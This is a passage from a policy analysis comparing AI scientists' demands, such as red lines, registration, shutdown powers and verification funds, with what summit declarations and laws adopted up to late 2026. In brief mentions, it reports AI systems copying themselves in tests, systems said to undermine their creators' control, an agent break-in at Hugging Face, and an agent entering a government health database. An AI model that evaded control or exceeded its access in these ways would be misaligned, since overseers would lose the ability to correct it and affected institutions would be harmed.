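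If the share were fixed, a company could meet it by relabeling much of its ordinary work as safety, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product. Auditors could apply a common definition, but someone would have to write one first. It is also doubtful whether there are enough experienced safety researchers to use so much money well. Part of it could pay for computing instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that computing makes up most of AI companies' expenses. For most developers, meeting the demand would therefore probably mean giving safety research a large share of their research chips, which they may find harder to give up than money.

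### Market access that depends on an audit

The Beijing signatories wanted access to global markets to depend on "domestic regulations meeting these global standards as determined by an international audit". The auditors would examine a country's rules rather than its models. If they found that a country let its developers skip essential tests, other governments would keep out its AI products until it changed its rules. Even careful companies based there would be hurt, so they would have a strong reason to lobby their government for better rules. American aviation regulators already do something similar. They assess whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards and limit flights by airlines from countries that do not.

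In the Seoul Declaration, leaders recognise "the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks". Interoperability makes it easier for a company to sell in several countries, but it does not shut anyone out of a market for having weak rules. In the Bletchley Declaration, by contrast, countries accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

A government could use such a system to protect its own companies from foreign competition. This would be harder with international auditors than if each country judged its rivals, but the rivals would have to agree on the auditors. The size of the American and Chinese markets is a more serious problem. A developer in either country could manage without many of its foreign customers, and few governments would want to cut themselves off from the best models to punish the United States or China.

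The EU now sets conditions on access to its own market. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. But European officials judge individual companies and models under European law, not other countries' regulations against a global standard.

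### An international body that can enforce

In Beijing, the scientists called for multilateral institutions "with enforcement mechanisms to ensure red lines are not crossed". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which the four IDAIS founders co-wrote, explains that voluntary cooperation seemed inadequate to them because existing initiatives "lack the mechanisms and institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness". The Venice statement is more cautious about who would enforce the rules. Its international body would set standards and verify that countries followed them, but states would penalize each other for violations.

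At Bletchley, governments preferred to work "through existing international fora". In Paris, they reaffirmed their commitment to a United Nations dialogue and scientific panel, and wanted to avoid "duplication". Neither the dialogue nor the panel can inspect a data centre or penalise a government.

The main objection is that no great power will let outsiders veto a technology it considers vital to its security. Under the Venice answer, states would police each other, which removes the threat of a world regulator, but the strongest states would be the hardest to punish. Recent behaviour by the United States and China supports the objection. The United States took part in the UN's Geneva dialogue only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings. The two countries agreed on their incident channel despite the mistrust described in *Despite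 trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), but a government can send an alert without letting anyone in to check it.

Some policy researchers still support binding global limits. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control. He thinks this would need the support of both the United States and China.

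### Funds for verification research

Verification means checking that a developer or a government is telling the truth about its AI systems. The Venice scientists proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, paid for by states, philanthropists and companies. The funds would support basic safety research and methods of checking claims without exposing secrets. These methods could include independent audits, software that records what a system did, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

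Suppose one country declares that its largest training run used 10²⁵ operations, and a rival suspects it used ten times as many. If the chips kept a tamper-proof record of the operations they performed, inspectors could add up the totals without seeing the model. Both sides would have to trust the chips, so the scientists wanted international teams to develop the methods together and try to break them.

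In the Seoul Statement of Intent, leaders mention "shared technical resources for purposes of advancing the science of AI safety" as a possible step. The platform launched in Paris covers "audit" and "financing", but for public-interest AI projects. No summit text mentions verification between states. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on verification, but in the engineering sense of checking whether a system works as its designers specified.

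The funds would pay only for research, so governments could find out what is possible without committing to anything. A rival may never trust a monitoring device in its most valuable chips, however many scientists have tested it. But the scientists pointed out that trusted verification methods had made international agreements possible before, despite geopolitical tension. Of the seven demands, this one required the least political commitment from governments, so its absence from the declarations is the hardest to excuse.

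### What became law without the summits

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the registration that the scientists wanted. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported. It must publish and update a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets, according to *Article 52 procedure*.

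This is narrower than the Oxford demand, because people who only use a model do not have to register. It also does not guarantee early warning. A company with 100,000 chips could decide on a training run, finish it within three days and still notify the Commission on time.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the powers officials have had since 2 August 2026. They can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall is the closest legal power to the shutdown the scientists proposed, though it covers only the European market. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers only if the dialogues are not enough.

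Enforcement has started slowly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, but developers of the most advanced models must already address loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

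California and New York have relied more on disclosure, through safety frameworks and incident reports. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Large developers must publish information about a new model when they release it. They must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do not have to register a training run before it begins.

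Since August 2023, two months before the Oxford meeting, China has required companies to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This gives the government a register and some control over what reaches the market, but the requirement doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The assessment mostly concerns the content a model produces for users. A company could train a far more dangerous system for internal use without having to file it under these rules.

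### Is there a pattern?

Most of the seven demands would bind states, cost money or need inspection, which might explain why governments left them out. The table compares their cost and need for inspection, and shows what had become law or practice by late 2026.

| Demand | Large public cost? | Inspection needed? | Nearest law or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | No | Some, to catch evasion | EU notification; Chinese filing on other grounds |
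| Data-centre monitoring | No | Yes | American reporting order, since rescinded |
| Shutdown of all copies | Some | Yes | EU power to have a model recalled |
| One third for safety | Yes | Of accounts | None known |
| Audited market access | No | Of other states' regulations | EU conditions on individual models |
| Enforcing body | Yes | Yes, across borders | None |
| Verification funds | Yes | No, though the research would make it easier | None on the proposed scale |

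Cost only partly explains the omissions. Safety institutes are expensive, yet leaders supported them in the Seoul Declaration. That support committed nobody to new spending, however, because Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had already launched theirs, according to the UK government's press release. The Seoul texts also omit the red lines on power seeking and cyberattacks, which would have cost nothing to mention. Reluctance to accept inspection is not a complete explanation either, because the Seoul ministers endorsed promoting outside evaluations of models.

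A simpler explanation is that governments avoid obligations of any kind in texts that need everyone's consent. Most of the evidence fits this. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that journalists at Seoul asked the British technology department when it would push for compulsory commitments from companies, and it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". But this explains only why the demands did not appear at full strength. Governments could have "noted the value" of registering large training runs, as they noted or recognised many other things, without promising anything.

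The EU's behaviour suggests that governments did not necessarily dislike the ideas. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act, which requires companies to notify the Commission of large models. The same day, the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which does not mention registration. European governments were willing to impose the duty through a law they had written and would enforce themselves. They may have seen no reason to raise it with the seven non-EU countries that also adopted the declaration.

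A single large jurisdiction can begin to meet the three demands that the EU has partly met on its own. It cannot do the same for an enforcing body or an international audit of regulations, because these require a government to accept outsiders' judgement of its conduct. The one-third rule is the main exception, since any government or company could adopt it immediately without anyone else's agreement, so its absence is probably due to money.

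## Where did the scientists take their proposals after Paris?

After Paris, the scientists took their proposals to a research conference in Singapore, to Chinese officials in Shanghai and to the United Nations. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, adopted none of these proposals. Its declaration, endorsed by 87 countries, does not mention frontier AI, red lines or risk. More than 300 prominent people, including all four founders of IDAIS, have asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. By early December, governments had not done so.

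### A research agenda from Singapore

In late April 2025, ten weeks after the Paris summit, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore. Bengio, Russell and Zhang helped to plan the meeting, which was not part of IDAIS. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The meeting led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that May.

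The document divides safety research into three areas: measuring the risks of a system, building systems that can be trusted, and monitoring and controlling them after release. These are meant to provide several layers of defence. If testers miss a dangerous ability, for example, monitoring might still catch the model using it.

The participants also gave a reason for rivals to cooperate on some AI research. Competing aircraft makers share safety information because a crash is bad for all of them. Similarly, China loses little if an American company learns how to stop its own model from escaping, and may well be safer as a result.

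The Singapore Consensus lists priorities for researchers and their funders but provides no funding itself. It places no duties on developers or governments, which made it much easier to agree on than the Venice emergency plan. Singapore's AI safety institute has since published a 2026 edition.

### The Shanghai statement

The fourth IDAIS meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, around the time of China's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference. It was mostly about deception by AI systems. The 32 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, all four IDAIS founders, and Xudong Pan of Fudan University, whose team had reported that AI systems copied themselves in tests. Two signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute.

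At Oxford the scientists had warned that future systems might escape human control. In Shanghai they wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. To cross the red line on deception that the scientists had drawn in Beijing 16 months earlier, a system must *consistently* mislead its designers or regulators. The Shanghai wording does not quite mean that any system had done so, but it describes systems on the way there.

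According to IDAIS, the statement makes three demands:

- Developers must give assurance that their advanced models are safe. This would include compulsory evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour, and monitoring before and after release.
- Countries should agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", supported by an international body that coordinates standards and verification.
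- Researchers should develop systems that are "safe by design", instead of adding safety measures to a finished model.

The main addition to the Beijing proposal is the word "verifiable", which reflects the Venice scientists' interest in checking rivals' claims. The organisers' account is softer on enforcement than the Beijing statement. The international body would coordinate, whereas the scientists in Beijing had wanted institutions with the power to make sure nobody crossed the lines.

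The scientists presented the text to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and Hinton privately discussed AI safety with officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Chinese leaders were hearing similar warnings from their own experts. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference that AI systems that can improve themselves could escape control.

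It is hard to say what came of these meetings. A year later, at the 2026 conference, Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) includes risk warning, emergency response and the aim that AI "always remains under human control". These are closer to the scientists' concerns than anything in the Paris text. But the phrase about human control did not originate with the Shanghai scientists, because it was already in China's own initiative of October 2023. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* therefore wrongly describes their statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control.

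### A call for red lines at the United Nations

In September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the opening of the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. It is much broader than IDAIS, with supporters including 15 winners of the Nobel or Turing prizes, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and more than 90 organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) signed the call.

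The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. No earlier text from the scientists had set governments a deadline for an agreement. The organisers want a treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, a way of checking compliance and an independent oversight body. They suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for the technical checks.

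The call's organisers leave the list of prohibitions to scientists and diplomats, and offer only examples. They cite the Beijing statement as a precedent, but their examples differ from it. Several are human uses of AI that the Beijing statement did not cover, such as mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and the sexual abuse of children. Their examples of AI behaviour omit power seeking and deception of developers, which the Beijing statement included.

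Some of the examples are also more lenient. The Beijing scientists ruled out any system able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The campaign's example forbids the "uncontrolled release" of such a system, so a company could build one and keep it contained. The campaign's example on self-replication requires only human authorisation, whereas the Beijing line also required human assistance. These changes bring the examples closer to the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul.

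A call without a fixed list of prohibitions can attract supporters more easily and gives diplomats the room they need to negotiate, but two governments could both endorse red lines and mean entirely different things. The organisers report that the same six dangers came up at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is some evidence of agreement, though the workshop participants were not a random sample of diplomats.

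### What 87 countries endorsed in New Delhi

The organisers of the call hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The summit was the largest so far, with about 600,000 visitors and delegations from more than 100 countries. India organised it around seven subjects, which it called "chakras":

- human capital, meaning skills and training
- access to AI for social empowerment
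- trustworthy AI
- energy efficiency
- AI in science
- wider access to computing power and other AI resources
- economic growth and social good

The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration has a section on each. In most of these sections, the signatories "take note" of a voluntary platform, charter or set of principles, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

The section closest to the scientists' concerns is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the countries "recognize the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They add that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They do not specify what might go wrong, and they set up only a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and advice for voluntary use.

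*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. It also mentions that the working group on this subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", so "safe" was changed to "secure" at some point. The declaration does not refer to the International AI Safety Report, although the second edition had come out that month. It also leaves out red lines, thresholds, catastrophic harm, outside testing and AI incidents, whereas even the Paris statement had a paragraph on safety.

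Press coverage made the New Delhi Declaration sound more substantial than it was. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the declaration's aims include ethical safeguards and transparency, but neither "ethical" nor "transparency" appears in the text.

The declaration's list of signatories is more impressive. An Indian embassy's copy lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agency that finances farming. Singh and colleagues give a later figure of 92 countries. China, Russia and every G7 country, including the United States and Britain, endorsed it. It was the first main summit declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China signed.

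Singh and colleagues see this as India successfully balancing very different approaches to AI. They also defend the change of subject, arguing that earlier summits had neglected the countries that will use AI without building it. A farmer or nurse in such a country has more immediate reason to care whether a model works in the local language than whether it could copy itself. This is a fair defence of the seven subjects India included, but it doesn't explain why India left out severe risks, since a paragraph on them would have taken nothing away from those subjects.

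The New Delhi declaration probably attracted so many signatures because it requires so little of its signatories. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged countries to build on American technology, but he could still accept a declaration made up of voluntary projects. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its reasons for not signing in Paris, since the New Delhi declaration is no clearer than the Paris text on global governance or national security.

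### What companies promised

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their AI systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. The statistics are due by the next summit, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The companies also promised to test their models better in neglected languages and cultural settings.

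Testing in more languages helps safety somewhat, because models sometimes follow their rules less well in other languages than in English. But neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities. The New Delhi commitments neither repeat the Seoul promise to stop if a model's risks became unacceptable nor report who had kept it.

Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was "a good sign" and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that participants had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome, much as in Paris.

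### London: a warning about the next twelve months

The IDAIS scientists met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, two months after the New Delhi summit. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement in English and Chinese. The statement is about people using AI to attack others. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, appears only near the end, as one of the future dangers.

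The scientists predict that within a year "non-state actors with minimal capacity" will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that used to require a government's resources, such as shutting down hospitals, water supplies or electricity grids. They think some damage is already likely and want to keep it from affecting whole societies. They also write that within two years frontier models went from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on biology tasks such as designing and troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

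The prediction runs until about April 2027, so it is too early to judge. It will also be hard to score, because the scientists did not define "certain" capabilities or "minimal" capacity. The year's best-known AI incident, the break-in at Hugging Face three months after the prediction, only partly supports it, because no criminal had directed the agents. The break-in was instead an example of the danger that the London scientists had left for later.

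They address their recommendations to states, and in particular to the United States and China, which they say have a special responsibility to coordinate. The main ones are much more specific than those in earlier statements:

| Subject | What the London scientists want |
|---|---|
| Powerful cyber models | Thresholds that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay |
| Access | Early access for trusted defenders, so that they can repair weaknesses first; identity checks for other users |
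| Information | Governments and companies share signs of AI-enabled attacks, including across borders |
| Open models | Developers remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data |
| Biological models | Tiers of oversight, like the safety levels of laboratories, with early access for the authorities |
| Made-to-order DNA | Compulsory screening of orders for dangerous sequences |

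Governments and developers would jointly set the thresholds for cyber models, and these would be "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". This proposal is stronger than anything governments or companies agreed at Seoul. The delay matters most for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

The scientists have retreated from the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. In London they accepted that AI systems capable of such attacks were arriving, and concentrated on who may use them and when, which is closer to the ministers' approach in Seoul. They had little choice, since a ban on building these systems does little good once several companies have built them.

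The new subject may be easier for governments to accept. Washington and Beijing both want to stop criminals and terrorists from attacking power grids, and each can see the value of that without trusting the other's intentions. Officials who regard loss of control as science fiction can still take cyberattacks seriously. But with this focus, the statement mostly leaves out states that use AI for attacks themselves.

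No legal compact exists so far. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September fits the request that the two countries share warnings, though it is unclear whether the channel covers the same threats.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines described several routes to an agreement by the end of 2026. The table shows how each had turned out by 5 December.

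| What the organisers hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Willing countries promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS groups | France made AI safety a priority of its G7 presidency; no agreed red lines are known |
| The UN scientific panel publishes a brief on red lines | Its first brief was about loss of control |
| Governments endorse initial red lines in New Delhi | The declaration does not mention them |
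| The UN dialogue in Geneva produces a document summarising them | They are not among the co-chairs' main points of agreement |
| A UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers opens negotiations | None known |

The organisers are more positive about their progress. They report contacts with diplomats from more than 20 countries, and write that political leaders including JD Vance have supported binding international guardrails on AI. The claim about Vance is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris or with American policy since.

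The idea has gained support within the UN. On 7 September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026).

Later that month, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control. France convened it 19 months after hosting the Paris summit, whose final statement left the subject out. The Hugging Face break-in happened between the summit and the meeting. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International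 Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Events like these seem to have done more to put loss of control on governments' agenda than any statement by scientists.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went furthest when he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He made the request on 23 November at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). This is close to what the scientists had asked for in Beijing and Venice. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December,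 and his deadline is almost a year later than the one in the Global Call.

The United States is the main obstacle. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council, Kratsios warned against letting international dialogue drift towards global governance. Other countries could sign a treaty without the Americans, as many did with the landmine ban, but a treaty on frontier AI that left out most of the leading developers would achieve much less.

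### Who the new routes reach and what they can bind

| Route | Main audience | What it can bind | How the demands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers and funders | Nothing | Narrower: research only |
| Shanghai statement | Governments and developers; presented to Chinese officials | Nothing | Firmer about the danger, softer on enforcement |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | All UN member states and the public | Nothing itself; it seeks a treaty | Stronger on law and timing, with no fixed list |
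| London statement | Governments, above all the United States and China | Nothing itself; it seeks a legal compact | Narrower subject, more detailed measures |
| Summit declarations | Governments that attend | Political promises only | The demands were weak at first, then absent |

None of the scientists' texts is binding, so in that sense the scientists lost nothing by looking beyond the summits. Governments do put their names to summit declarations, which has some value when a declaration contains a clear promise, but the New Delhi declaration contains hardly any promises.

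The UN can do more in principle, because a treaty binds the states that ratify it and the Security Council can impose obligations on every member. But the United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, and a treaty takes years to negotiate. The London scientists were worried about the next twelve months, and an agreement between the two governments, or laws where frontier developers work, would be much faster.

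### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the expected cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and says that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

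The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned after New Delhi, but it refers to how AI is used, while most of the scientists' demands concern how companies develop and test it. The published plans do not mention frontier risk, red lines or loss of control.

Other signs suggest a focus on access and trust. At the UN dialogue in July, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said his country wanted to emphasise workable rules and the participation of developing countries (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). Recent talks between India and Switzerland covered data governance, sustainable data centres and access to computing power (Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026)).

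The Geneva agenda is not final. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, writes in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the framework should stay "sufficiently open to accommodate developments" in the field. Researchers can take part in consultations and preparatory events before the summit. As in Paris, the scientists are too late to choose the theme, but they probably still have time to propose a paragraph on severe risks before the Swiss circulate a first draft.
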